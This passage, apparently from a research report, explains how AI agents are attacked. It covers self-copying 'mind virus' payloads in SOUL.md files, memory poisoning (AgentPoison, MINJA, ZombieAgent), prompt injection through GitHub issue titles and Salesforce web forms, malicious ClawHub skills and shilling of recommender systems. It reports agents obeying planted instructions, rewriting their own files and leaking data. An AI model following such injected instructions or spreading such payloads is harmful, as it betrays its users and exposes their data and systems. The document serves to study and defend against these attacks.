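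The idea faded for two reasons. Agents were often reluctant to overwrite the default SOUL.md, so the payload blended with the helpful character already described there. Each agent also restated the message in its own words, which tended to make it more acceptable. The infection rate did not fall, however. Agents still passed something on, which would be a nuisance to their owners but no use to an adversary with a particular goal.

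The researchers then bred new payloads in the chain itself, measuring whether infected agents still expressed the original view when asked questions that never mentioned the payload, such as a request for advice on shutting down a fleet of old AI agents. Some of the new payloads kept their meaning over many hops, but others that did well in the two-hop tests lost theirs in longer chains.

The payloads that lasted included instructions to copy them word for word. Gemini 3 Flash often complied when told to replace its whole SOUL.md with the payload. Haiku complied less often, so its payloads included instructions to create additional files and share exact copies of those. The search moved from persuasion to verbatim copying because exact copies don't change as they spread. They are also easier to find, because a company that discovers one can search its agents' files for the same wording.

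Many of the bred payloads used similar language about resonance, echoes, consciousness and secret protocols. Papadopoulos and colleagues think models may associate such language with the spread of ideas, but they do not think a payload needs it to spread. A language model wrote the variants, so the style may partly reflect that model's writing habits. OpenAI's email payload read like a routine office request, so a filter built to catch mystical language would have missed it.

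### Which agents resist

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the action payloads. Even when the researchers put a payload directly into its SOUL.md, it deleted the text and warned the other agent. The researchers also failed to breed a harmless payload that would spread on Sonnet. Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant too, though less so when its SOUL.md contained no character description. Both models treated self-copying as a reason to refuse, regardless of the payload's other instructions.

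GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, although both had resisted the idea of AI dominance in the coding team. A model can evidently refuse an openly harmful goal and still pass on a payload that looks like routine maintenance, so testing it with one kind of payload is a poor way to predict how it will handle the other.

Agents with an empty SOUL.md were also easier to infect than agents with jobs to do. The jobs helped mainly by distracting infected agents, which often returned to their unfinished projects instead of spreading the payload. A well-defined character did not reliably protect an agent. One that spoke like a pirate accepted the download payload, ran the script and promised to pass it on. Agents were considerably more suspicious of the same payloads when the researchers told them they were on a social network.

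The most effective change was adding a paragraph to SOUL.md that warned the agent about "mind viruses", described as patterns of thought that try to spread themselves. Agents with this warning were immune to every payload tested, and attempts to breed new payloads that could overcome it failed. In many cases, the warned agent also convinced the infected agent to remove the payload from its own SOUL.md.

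The warning worked so well partly because these payloads were easy to recognise. They were requests for the agent to rewrite its own instructions and recruit others, which is exactly what the warning described. OpenAI's email example contained only a request to end a reply with a quotation, and an agent might not recognise that as a self-spreading idea. The warning also doesn't cover false claims such as the Tarrow's recall, which spread without any request to pass them on.

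### Simulated and real social networks

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, connected tens of thousands of them at its peak. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a local imitation called Clawstagram, where a payload had to spread through posts instead of private messages. The same search that had succeeded in the chain did not find a payload that spread on Clawstagram.

The payload failed to spread partly because agents distrusted strangers and partly because it competed with the unrelated posts around it. When an agent did take it up, its reposts contained only a weak version, which never infected another agent.

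The researchers got moderate spread on Gemini 3 Flash only by adding a conventional computer virus. They changed the script in the download payload so that running it overwrote the agent's SOUL.md with an infected version. The post then just had to persuade an agent to run the script, which did the copying. A warning could still stop the agent from running it. Ordinary security measures, such as blocking downloads from unknown sources or making SOUL.md read-only, would work against this attack even if the model followed every injected instruction.

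Papadopoulos and colleagues also examined activity on the real Moltbook. They identified several attempts to start a mind virus but found no evidence that any had spread very successfully. This finding agrees with the simulation and is the best available evidence on whether self-copying payloads spread in practice. However, it covers only one public network, so it would not include a payload passing between two companies' private email assistants.

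They conclude that mind viruses are a real but currently limited risk, because the payloads are fragile, take some effort to create and are fairly easy to block. The results from Clawstagram and Moltbook support that judgement for open networks, where agents run on different models and read many competing messages. The judgement is less certain for a company whose agents all run on the same model, because wording that works on one agent will probably work on the rest, and messages come from colleagues instead of strangers. The warning paragraph protects only agents whose owners have added it, and the standard SOUL.md the researchers took from OpenClaw did not include one.

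These attacks may also become easier to create. Papadopoulos and colleagues used a simple search and avoided advanced prompt injection methods, whereas OpenAI trained a model specifically to find attacks. Nobody has yet reported running payloads from such a model through a long chain of agents, so the infection rates measured so far may understate what a well-equipped attacker could achieve.

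## Stored memory and shared records

Many assistants now keep notes between conversations, so a web page can influence an answer months after the assistant read it. The persistent files that carried self-copying payloads are one form of this memory. A payload in memory can do damage without copying itself, because the assistant's software retrieves it whenever it seems relevant.

### From a web page to the assistant's own knowledge

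*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on memory, reduces memory to two operations:

new memory = U(old memory, latest session)

retrieved notes = ρ(memory, new request)

U stands for whatever the software does when a session ends, such as extracting facts, linking them or merging them with older notes. ρ stands for retrieval at the start of the next session. The attacker only has to inject content into one session, for example through a tool result, and changes neither operation.

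Suppose a clerk at the hospital asks an assistant in May to summarise some articles on infusion pumps, and one of them is the false page about the Tarrow. The page's claim passes through four steps before it affects an order in September, and each step removes some evidence of where the claim came from.

- **Writing.** The assistant saves a short note in its own words: "Tarrow: recalled in March, valve faults." The note leaves out the page's address. It also doesn't show whether the assistant read this on a website or heard it from the clerk.
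- **Storage.** The note sits among others that record what the clerk really said. The software may merge two of them into "Needs pumps for ward 6, avoid Tarrow." Half of that is the clerk's requirement and half is a stranger's claim.
- **Retrieval.** The software picks the notes that most resemble the new request, much as a search system picks documents. The note arrives without the May conversation, which would have shown that the assistant had the page open.
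- **Use.** The model reads the note as background about the clerk and leaves the Tarrow off the order. It has no source to cite, and the clerk may have forgotten the page.

The claim has also gained authority, because an assistant treats planted memories as the user's legitimate preferences (Microsoft, 2026), whereas it might have treated the page with some suspicion.

In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) identified four channels through which content can enter an agent's memory. Agents that wrote to memory and retrieved from it more aggressively were easier to exploit, and existing defences against prompt injection did not cover these attacks. One likely reason is that such defences examine content as it arrives from outside, while a stored payload arrives later from the agent's own notes.

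### An attacker who can write to the memory

Early experiments gave the attacker extensive access. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, assumed the attacker could add entries to an agent's memory or knowledge base and get a trigger phrase into the user's request. The attacker could also inspect the program that computes embeddings, although triggers designed for one such program often worked with others.

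The agents in these tests look up past tasks that resemble the new one and use them as worked examples. Chen and colleagues therefore searched for a trigger that would move any request containing it away from all ordinary requests. The search maximises

distance from ordinary requests − λ × spread of the triggered requests

where both terms are average distances between embeddings and λ sets the balance between them. The planted entries contain the same trigger, so they become the nearest neighbours of any triggered request. The search also favours triggers that read naturally and lead the model to the attacker's chosen action.

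Chen and colleagues planted 20 entries among a driving agent's 23,000 stored experiences, four among a question-answering agent's 10,000 passages, and two among a hospital records agent's roughly 700 experiences. On average, the agents retrieved only planted entries for 81.2 percent of requests containing the attack's trigger. The attack had its intended final effect, such as a collision, in 62.6 percent of cases. The success rate of more than 80 percent in the paper's abstract seems to refer to retrieval. Accuracy on requests without the trigger hardly changed.

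The hospital agent originally had only four stored experiences. Almost every attack that Chen and colleagues tried worked well against a memory that small, so they added the other 700 experiences to make the test harder.

### An attacker who can only ask questions

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that works without most of this access. The attacker is an ordinary user who sends queries and reads the replies. But the attack requires all users to share one memory, which developers often choose because it gives the agent more examples to learn from.

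Suppose the attacker wants anyone who asks about patient A's prescriptions to receive patient B's. The attacker first asks an ordinary question about A and adds a false explanation that A's data is now in B's record. The agent looks up B, then stores the question and its own reasoning as a completed task. The attacker then repeats the question with part of the explanation removed, and the agent retrieves the stored task as an example and looks up B again. After four or five rounds of cuts, the attacker is asking only the ordinary question about A, but the stored reasoning still leads to B. When a nurse later asks about A, her question closely resembles the stored one, so the agent retrieves that task and follows the same reasoning.

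In the final record, the lie appears only in the agent's reasoning, so anyone who checked only the user's half would find nothing wrong.

Dong and colleagues tested a shopping agent, a hospital records agent and a general question-answering agent, all running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. The attacker's queries produced the intended malicious record 98.2 percent of the time. The agents then followed the attacker's reasoning on 76.8 percent of other users' queries about the targeted subject. This second rate ranged from 57 percent for patient records to 98.9 percent for the shopping agent on GPT-4o. Performance on unrelated requests fell by less than 2 percent for the shopping and hospital agents, so their operators would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

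These results came from memories that started with four entries or none, the condition Chen and colleagues had considered too easy. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) similarly criticises the settings as largely idealised. Dong and colleagues did vary the number of genuine queries while keeping the number of malicious records the same. The table gives the percentage of victims' queries for which the attack succeeded.

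| Agent and target | 25 genuine queries | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records, patients | 69 | 61 | 44 | 31 |
| Hospital records, medications | 96 | 88 | 82 | 89 |
| Shopping, products | 99 | 98 | 97 | 98 |

Dong and colleagues suggest that the attack weakened on patient records because those queries are short and similar, which makes the malicious records harder to retrieve. A hospital's agent would soon collect far more than 100 genuine records, so the attack might rarely succeed there in practice. The other two rows show no decline, but 100 queries is too few to predict what would happen after a year of use. An attacker could also send more queries, or send them just before the victim's.

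Using GPT-4o to filter the queries gave uneven results. When its instructions described this trick, it caught 131 of 135 attack queries about patients but none of the 135 aimed at the shopping agent. With more general instructions, it caught 53 of the shopping agent attacks but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries about patients.

### Assistants that choose what to remember

The hospital agent stored every completed task, but a consumer assistant usually saves only selected facts. *MemPoison* (2026) argues that earlier attacks relied on simplifying assumptions, and that a payload must survive this selection and still be retrievable later. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) objects that one earlier attack using malicious web pages required the agent to store the same payload hundreds of times, so software that removes duplicates would have stopped it.

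Selection rarely stopped the attack in *Hidden in Memory* (2026), which tested assistants through their normal interfaces. The attack planted the intended memory in 24 of 25 cases each on ChatGPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in 22 of 25 on Kimi K2.6.

In tests where a separate program managed the memory, attacks that planted a memory rarely succeeded unless the later request was related to the attacker's goal. With a related request, attacks on a model's general behaviour succeeded from start to finish in 41 to 74 percent of cases, depending on the model, and attacks meant to cause a particular action succeeded in 3 to 66 percent. With an unrelated request, the rates were at most 1 and 5 percent, respectively. The most effective memories looked like useful background, such as a preference or a task requirement.

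The note about the Tarrow has that form. It would probably do nothing while the clerk asked about staff rotas, then come up again at the next order for pumps. As with a backdoor, tests on unrelated tasks would miss it.

### Links that plant recommendations

Companies already try to plant memories in AI assistants for advertising. Microsoft examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts designed to leave a lasting recommendation in the assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 real businesses, one of which sold security products, in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance.

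Many of the links sat behind a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page. Clicking the button opens the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. The visitor gets a useful summary and may never notice the second instruction. Because the text appears where the visitor would type, the assistant receives it as the user's words. A system that labels web content as untrusted would therefore mislabel this text before anything reached memory.

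Some prompts included whole passages of sales copy for the AI to store. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools, including a ready-made package for websites. The tools' makers promote them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

The count covers attempts in real use, and Microsoft did not report how many of them changed an assistant's advice. It found that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. Several previously reported behaviours no longer occurred in its own assistant, Copilot. Users can view and delete what Copilot has saved.

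The practice could also help an adversary unconnected to the company. Many of these websites have comments or forums, and Microsoft warns that an assistant that has learned to trust a site may also trust what strangers post there.

### ZombieAgent

Stored instructions can also make an assistant leak its user's data. *ZombieAgent*, by the security company Radware, demonstrates such an attack on ChatGPT. The user shares a file with ChatGPT once, and instructions in the file add two rules to ChatGPT's memory. Under the first rule, whenever the user sends a message, ChatGPT must read an email from the attacker with a specific subject line and follow the instructions in it. Under the second, it must save any sensitive information the user shares.

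OpenAI had already tried to prevent such attacks from using memory. Once ChatGPT had used a connected service such as Gmail, it could not use memory in the same chat, and it would not open an attacker's web addresses if they came from memory. Radware found that ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then Gmail. The rule in memory didn't need to contain a web address because the email supplied the addresses. An attacker could also change the instructions later by sending another email with the same subject.

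Radware showed that false facts in memory can also do harm. It manipulated a stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice.

Radware reported no criminal use of the attack. It informed OpenAI on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December. According to Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, OpenAI limited which links from emails the agent may open. That restriction closes the route the data took out, but would not by itself stop a file from adding a false illness to someone's medical history. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* compares such narrow fixes to a highway authority responding to a small car's crash with a guardrail that does nothing for larger vehicles.

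### A web form that becomes a customer record

A company's database can act as a memory for every agent that reads it. Salesforce's customer-tracking software has a standard feature called Web-to-Lead, a form that any visitor to a company's website can fill in. The visitor's text goes directly into a customer record.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* describes how the security firm Zenity used this form to attack Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. In the attack, which Zenity calls SalesBleed, a stranger hides instructions in the form. When an agent later processes the record as part of its normal work, it follows the instructions, looks up company names and deal sizes, and sends them out through DNS, the internet's address look-up system. This route got around Salesforce's controls on outgoing links. The attacker needs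 no account, and no employee has to click on anything.

SalesBleed was a demonstration, and Infosecurity Magazine mentions no real victims. Zenity reported the flaws in June 2026, Salesforce finished fixing the gap in its link controls on 18 August, and Zenity published its findings on 24 September.

Zenity had already demonstrated this route in August 2025, showing that instructions planted through Salesforce's web forms stay inactive until a user's query brings up the record. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Noma Security found a flaw in Agentforce in July 2025 that also relied on Web-to-Lead and was rated 9.4 out of 10 for severity. The 2026 fix, like OpenAI's, stopped data from getting out. Zenity warns that any agent carries the same risk if it reads strangers' submissions, displays links or images, and has access to sensitive data.

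### Removing a poisoned record

Microsoft advises users to look through their assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. This works for a note that still names the company it promotes, but it may fail once the assistant has written other notes based on it.

*MemoryDojo* describes the software as building each new state of the memory from the previous one. Suppose the hospital's assistant saves the false recall in May and relies on it in June to write "Shortlist for ward 6: Linnet, Corrie." The June note mentions neither the Tarrow nor a recall. Even if staff delete the May note and every other note about recalls, the shortlist remains, and the September order still leaves out the Tarrow.

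To remove the claim's influence completely, the hospital would have to restore the memory as it stood before the May session and repeat every later update without that session. It can do this only if it has kept the old conversations. The new notes might also differ from the old ones because a model doesn't always summarise a conversation the same way twice. Restoring a copy from April would be simpler, but the assistant would lose everything staff have told it since.

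Deleting notes also leaves copies elsewhere in place. The clerk may have emailed the shortlist to a colleague, or another agent may have copied it into a supplier's record. An assistant that reads the original page again may also write the same note again. Conversely, in Radware's attack, a user who deleted only the malicious email would have left a rule in memory that applied to the next one.

Clean-up would be easier if every note listed the sessions and earlier notes it was based on. The hospital could then trace the false page to the shortlist. The list of sources wouldn't show whether the Tarrow would have made the shortlist without the recall, so somebody would still have to judge that.

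## Software pipelines that act on an AI system's output

A poisoned note has no effect until a model reads it, and the model may still reject it. Ordinary software does not evaluate content in this way. An update program installs a new version because it comes from the usual address, and a recruitment program puts a CV on the interview list because its score is high enough. When such software acts on an AI system's output, the model may be the last component that could reject the content.

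Software development is the best-documented case. Programmers download packages, or bundles of other people's code, from public collections called registries, such as npm. A build system then combines the packages with the programmers' own code into a finished program, often every night and unattended. These steps were automated long before language models, but adding a model gives strangers a new way into this process because the model can turn a sentence they wrote into a command.

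### From an issue title to a software release

Cline is an open-source AI coding assistant that runs inside a code editor or as a command-line program from npm. Its makers develop it on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an issue to report a bug or make a request. On 21 December 2025, they added an agent running Anthropic's Claude to read each new issue and write a first response.

*Clinejection* (Adnan Khan, 2026) describes how this exposed Cline's releases. The software pasted the title of each issue into Claude's instructions, and Claude could run any command on the temporary machine where it worked. A stranger could therefore write a title that told Claude to install a package. Installing a package can immediately run a script inside it, so Claude would have no chance to inspect the code first.

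On GitHub, the agent could read Cline's source code but not change it, and it did not have the credentials for publishing releases. Khan's way around these limits was the cache, which stores files so that automated jobs don't have to download the same components every time. The agent's job shared a cache with the job that published Cline's nightly test version.

Nobody can overwrite an entry in this cache, but since November 2025 GitHub has deleted the least recently used entries as soon as the total exceeds 10 gigabytes. An attacker with control of the agent's machine could fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine entries, then save altered files under the same names. At about 2 a.m. UTC, the nightly job would load those files and run the attacker's code. The job had access to publishing credentials that also worked for Cline's official releases.

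| Receiver | What it would receive | Why it would accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, reading issues | An instruction in a title | The title was part of its instructions |
| Shared cache | Junk, then altered files | Any job on the main branch could write to it |
| Nightly build | Altered components | They had the expected names |
| npm | A new version of Cline | The sender had a valid credential |
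| Programmers' machines | The new version | It came from Cline's official package |

Only the first receiver is a language model. After that step, the attack no longer depends on persuading anything.

Khan demonstrated only the first step. In a copy of Cline's source code repository, Claude ran his code in every attempt. He reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and tried repeatedly to reach the company over the next five weeks, but got no substantive reply. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes.

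### What the attacker did

By then, someone had already tried the attack on Cline itself. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, used an AI tool and an archive of public GitHub activity to reconstruct it. On 28 January, an account whose name imitated GitHub's automation account opened an issue titled as a performance problem, with an instruction to install a package. About five minutes later, the account closed the issue and changed its title to "user error". Khan's trial issues had been visible in his public test repository since 2 January, and Bargury concludes that the attacker copied the method from there.

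The evidence for the next steps is less direct. Cline's nightly job failed in unusual ways between 31 January and 3 February, and Khan recognised the traces of a cache-poisoning tool he had published. He considered the issue-reading agent the most obvious way in but could not confirm it. On 10 February an anonymous person emailed him, claiming to have working credentials for Cline. Khan warned Cline, which replied that it had replaced all the credentials.

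In *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, Rizwan (2026) explains that staff had deleted the wrong npm credential and left the exposed one active. They had checked npm's management page, which listed no active credentials, but the page did not show the exposed one.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used that credential to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. It differed from the previous release only in its version number and an added script that installed OpenClaw, the program for running personal AI agents. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later. Its editor extensions had separate credentials, which staff had replaced correctly, and Cline found no unauthorised versions of the extensions.

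In *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, written for the security firm StepSecurity, Likhith (2026) puts the number of downloads at about 4,000. This figure doesn't measure how many machines were affected, since one machine can download a package several times and automated systems download packages too. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

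Security firms disagreed about how much harm the release did. Likhith calls OpenClaw a dangerous payload because it normally runs a permanent background service with wide access to the user's files and passwords. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs rated the impact as low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the script neither installed nor started this service. Plate's account of what the release did is more convincing. But the attacker could have used the credential to put any code into the package, so the harm was limited only by what they chose to include.

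Bargury thinks the attacker was probably a bug hunter giving a demonstration. A day earlier, the same account had attacked a test repository belonging to the software company New Relic, and Bargury describes that repository as an invitation to bug hunters. Bargury is inferring this from the account's behaviour, since nobody has identified the person behind it.

The payload added another agent to the chain. A Grith blog post quoted by Krebs on Security (2026) calls the incident "the supply chain equivalent of confused deputy". Programmers had authorised Cline to act for them, and Cline's package passed that authority to an agent they had never evaluated.

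StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the release after 14 minutes because someone had published it by hand from a user account, without the signed record that links a package to its source code and build. Likhith reports that all earlier legitimate releases came through an automated system that created such records, although Rizwan mentions the records only for version 2.4.0 and later. npm accepted the release without a record because the credential was valid. The attacker never changed Cline's source code, so reading it would not have helped, just as reading source code did not help against Thompson's compiler.

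Rizwan compares Cline's original setup to giving every GitHub user a command line on Cline's machines. Cline has since removed the jobs that used AI to read issues, stopped using the cache in jobs that publish releases, and got rid of permanent npm credentials.

### Skills that agents install

The Cline attacker had to work through several systems to get code onto programmers' machines, but an attacker could upload code directly to ClawHub, a public marketplace of skills for OpenClaw. Skills are packages of instructions, often with code, that teach an agent a task such as summarising videos. According to Xakep (2026), a Russian technology magazine, the only requirement for uploading one was a GitHub account at least a week old.

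Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the security firm Koi, audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub with the help of his own OpenClaw agent. Koi (2026) reports that 341 of them, about 12 percent, were malicious and that 335 of these seemed to come from a single campaign. By 16 February the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had found 824 malicious ones, about 8 percent of the total. Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, cites a higher estimate from Bitdefender, which found malicious payloads in about 17 percent of the skills it analysed from the platform's first few weeks.

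Most of the malicious skills in Koi's first audit contained no obvious malware, but their professional-looking documentation listed a program to download from elsewhere among the prerequisites. On Windows, the download was a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners can't look inside. On a Mac, it led to Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent out for stealing passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. A user could follow these instructions by hand, or an agent with command-line access could do it for them.

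Of the other six skills, three were aimed mainly at cryptocurrency traders and required a fake authentication tool. Two appeared to provide working searches of a prediction market, but a line deep in their code gave an outsider control of the machine whenever someone ran a search. A reviewer who checked only the installation steps would have missed that line. The last skill posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's stored credentials to the skill's author.

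A malicious skill needs no further trick once it is installed. Unit 42 points out that a skill has the agent's full authority, so it can act through every account the agent is logged in to. If the hospital's purchasing agent ran on OpenClaw, a price-comparison skill could send orders.

### A harmless skill at the top of the ranking

ClawHub displayed each skill's download count, which users could take as a sign of quality. Jamieson O'Reilly, a hacker who tests security, showed that the count could be inflated. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* reports that he published a skill called "What Would Elon Do" and wrote a script that added 4,000 downloads to its count. Users who ran the skill saw a message saying they had been "harmlessly" hacked.

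Later accounts left out that the skill was a demonstration. Chang, Narajala and Habler, writing for Cisco, ran it through a scanner and called it "functionally malware". They found that it silently sent data to a server controlled by its author and told the agent to bypass its safety guidelines. They also noted that someone had inflated its ranking to first place. Xakep then presented it as the most popular of the malicious skills, directly after describing Koi's audit, although Koi's list of 341 names does not include it.

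Cisco's description of the code may well be accurate, since a demonstration can use the same methods as an attack, but it is a mistake to treat the code as part of the criminal campaign. O'Reilly's test shows that an adversary could have gotten a skill to the top of the ranking with a short script, and that download counts are a poor measure of how many people the real malicious skills reached.

### Files and names that agents take on trust

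An adversary can also put instructions in the files that come with a software project. Google Cloud describes one such file in a folder labelled as a coding challenge. When a programmer opens the folder, the code editor reads the file, and the file's settings cause hidden code to download and run. Conventional security scanners did not detect the file for several days. An analyst at Mandiant, Google's security firm, confirmed that it was malicious, and Google linked it to a known group of attackers.

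In June 2026 Mozilla's 0DIN team gave the coding agent Claude Code a repository with no obvious malicious code. According to eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026), the ordinary setup steps could lead the agent to fetch a command from DNS and run it, which gave an outsider control of the programmer's machine. Scanning the repository beforehand would not have revealed the command, because it was stored outside the repository.

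Many coding agents also load standing instructions from a file, often called AGENTS.md, in their working folder. The folder's owner normally writes this file, so an agent has reason to follow it. If a stranger wrote the file, as can happen with a downloaded project, the agent loads it the same way it would load the owner's instructions.

Sometimes a trusted organisation publishes the dangerous instruction by mistake. Some websites provide a file called llms.txt, a guide to the site for language models. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) reports that researchers at an Israeli start-up scanned 6,214 web domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. They found 8,265 of these files, and 120 of them, each on a different site, pointed to packages or domain names that nobody had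 registered.

Anyone could have claimed those names. The researchers registered a handful and published packages that contacted their server when run. The first contact came within an hour. Only about 2 percent of the domains had the problem, but this attack leaves the adversary unusually little to do. A respected company's website already contains the instruction, so the adversary only has to supply the package it names.

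A model can create the same opening by inventing a plausible package name while it writes code. The installation fails if no package has that name, and the programmer notices the mistake, but it succeeds if an adversary has guessed the name and registered it. The false content then starts in the model's own output, and the registry supplies working code under the invented name.

### Software that acts on a verdict

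AI systems also score or judge items, and other software uses the results to sort, publish or reject them. A job applicant who hides a command in a CV is attacking this kind of system. In 2025, journalists and researchers found similar hidden instructions in scientific manuscripts, addressed to AI systems that peer reviewers might be using.

A score removes more evidence of a hidden command than a summary does. A recruiter may become suspicious of a summary full of unlikely praise, but a score of nine out of ten looks the same whether the applicant earned it or the model followed a hidden command. If the software shows the recruiter only the ten highest scores, the command pushes another applicant off the list, and nobody has a reason to look at that person's CV again.

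Security scanners face the same difficulty because they have to read material written by the people they are meant to catch. A language model can help. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, has an AI tool that flagged the malicious coding-challenge file from its likely behaviour while the conventional programs missed it. Chang and colleagues built a scanner for skills that combines a language model with other kinds of analysis. An adversary could try to write a skill's documentation so that the model classifies the skill as safe. If a marketplace published every skill that passed, one wrong verdict would make a malicious skill available to every agent using it.

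Verdicts from people can be just as easy to manipulate when software acts on them automatically. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, said it was impossible to check the huge number of skills people submitted, so he let users report suspicious ones. Xakep reports that ClawHub hides a skill by default once more than three different users report it. That rule can remove malware quickly, but four accounts could also hide a competitor's honest skill or one that warns about malware. Koi later found fake security scanners among the malicious skills, so users looking for protection could have installed one.

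## Recommendation systems, rankings and chatbots that learn from users

Fake downloads could raise a skill's ranking on ClawHub because the marketplace treated users' actions as a sign of quality. Recommendation systems use such signs to choose most of what they show. A false five-star rating is a false claim about a product, and the system passes it on to other people as a prediction, a ranking or a badge.

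### Fake customers

Suppose a website that sells medical equipment recommends products to hospitals. Many such sites use collaborative filtering, which predicts how a customer would rate a product from the ratings of customers with similar tastes. The system compares the hospital's past ratings with everyone else's and picks the customers who agree with it most, its neighbours. It then calculates a weighted average:

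predicted rating = Σ (s × r) / Σ s

where r is a neighbour's rating of the product, s is that neighbour's similarity to the hospital, and Σ means the sum over all neighbours who rated the product.

Suppose ten genuine neighbours gave the Tarrow's rival an average of 2.5 out of 5. The rival's maker creates five fake customers, who each give it a 5. If all 15 neighbours are equally similar to the hospital, the predicted rating rises from 2.5 to (10 × 2.5 + 5 × 5) / 15 = 3.33. If the fake customers are twice as similar to the hospital as the genuine ones are, it rises to 3.75.

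The fake customers only affect recommendations if the system picks them as neighbours, so they also have to rate other products. *A Deep Dive into Fairness, Bias, Threats, and Privacy in Recommender Systems* (2024) describes several ways to choose these ratings. In an average attack, each fake customer gives every other product its average rating, which makes the profile look typical. A segment attack targets a particular group of customers, but the adversary needs to know a lot about its preferences.

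Researchers call this shilling, and *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (2024) cites work on it from as early as 2004. An attacker can use it to push a product up or "nuke" a competitor's. *Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles* (2022) reports that researchers had attacked YouTube, Google Search, Amazon and Yelp this way in experiments, and that Sony, Amazon and eBay had said they suffered real attacks.

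### Genuine clicks on a falsely promoted product

Many sites also learn from clicks, which can keep a false ranking in place after the adversary stops. Suppose the Tarrow and its rival are equally attractive, and 2 percent of the buyers who see either pump click on it. At first the site shows each pump to 1,000 buyers a week, so each gets 20 clicks. The fake ratings then move the rival up the page. Now 5,000 buyers see it and 100 click, while 500 see the Tarrow and 10 click. The rival has ten times as many clicks, all from real buyers, so a system that ranks by clicks keeps it at the top.

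A site can weaken this loop, but not remove it, by dividing clicks by views, which gives 2 percent for both pumps. Some of the effect remains because people click more readily on whatever is at the top of a list. Bad experiences with the rival may eventually lower its rating. But if the site only deletes the five fake customers, the genuine clicks they caused will still count in the rival's favour.

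### Fake trends on Twitter

The best measurements of false popularity on a large platform are several years old. In *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks*, Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues (2019) studied Twitter's list of trending topics in Turkey. They signed up a decoy account for a service that promised free followers and collected users' login details. The account soon began posting tweets about topics that were about to trend and deleting them shortly afterwards. It did so 563 times in six months. The tweets consisted of unrelated Turkish words, apparently chosen by a program to get past spam filters.

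The attack worked because Twitter still counted tweets after they were deleted. In 71 percent of cases, the attackers had deleted all their tweets before the topic reached the list. A user who clicked on the topic therefore saw no sign of the attack, and the attackers' clients could be the first to post about the topic.

To find more cases, Elmas and colleagues searched an archive of 1 percent of all tweets, which also recorded deletions. They flagged a topic if the archive held at least four deleted tweets of this kind about it (about 400 on the whole platform) and more than 45 percent of all such tweets about it had been deleted. On hand-labelled topics, this rule produced no false positives and missed about 1 percent of attacks. They found 32,895 fake trends between June 2015 and September 2019, promoted by more than 108,000 accounts. Some accounts belonged to real people who had lost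 control of them.

In the summer of 2019, fake trends made up an average of 47.5 percent of Turkey's daily top five and 26.7 percent of its top ten. They also made up 19.7 percent of the worldwide top ten. The share in Turkey peaked during a rerun of Istanbul's mayoral election, just after the period began, so an ordinary summer might have had fewer fake trends. Elmas and colleagues found no clear cases of this technique in other countries.

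The effect of a fake trend depended on how genuine users responded. They ignored an advertisement for a café, but popular accounts took up a slogan supporting one of the Istanbul candidates, and a slogan telling Syrians to get out caused a public controversy. Fake trends that entered the top ten stayed on the list for a median of 105 minutes, compared with 60 minutes for other top-ten trends, although repeated attacks may explain some of the difference. Elmas and colleagues told Twitter about the problem in July 2019 and again in June 2020, but the attacks were still going on in February 2021.

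### What is known about current platforms

Outsiders can no longer easily repeat such a study. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026) had to use records of 43 campaigns that Twitter took down between 2018 and 2021, and Twitter no longer provides even those.

For *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, a study for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts bought fake engagement on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok, VKontakte, X and Bluesky between September and November 2025 to see what happened to it. According to PPC Land, they paid about 252 euros for more than 100,000 likes, views and other interactions from over 30,000 fake accounts, or roughly a quarter of a cent per interaction. Four weeks later, most platforms had left the majority of the accounts and interactions in place. VKontakte did best, removing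 96 percent of the identified fake accounts.

The experiment shows that fake engagement is cheap and often isn't removed, but it doesn't show how much that engagement changes what a platform recommends. A platform could leave a fake like visible but ignore it in its rankings. Coordinated campaigns still run, however. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) describes accounts that posted identical content promoting one political candidate within five minutes of each other. When the researchers looked again, the number of such accounts had doubled.

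### Product descriptions written for AI buyers

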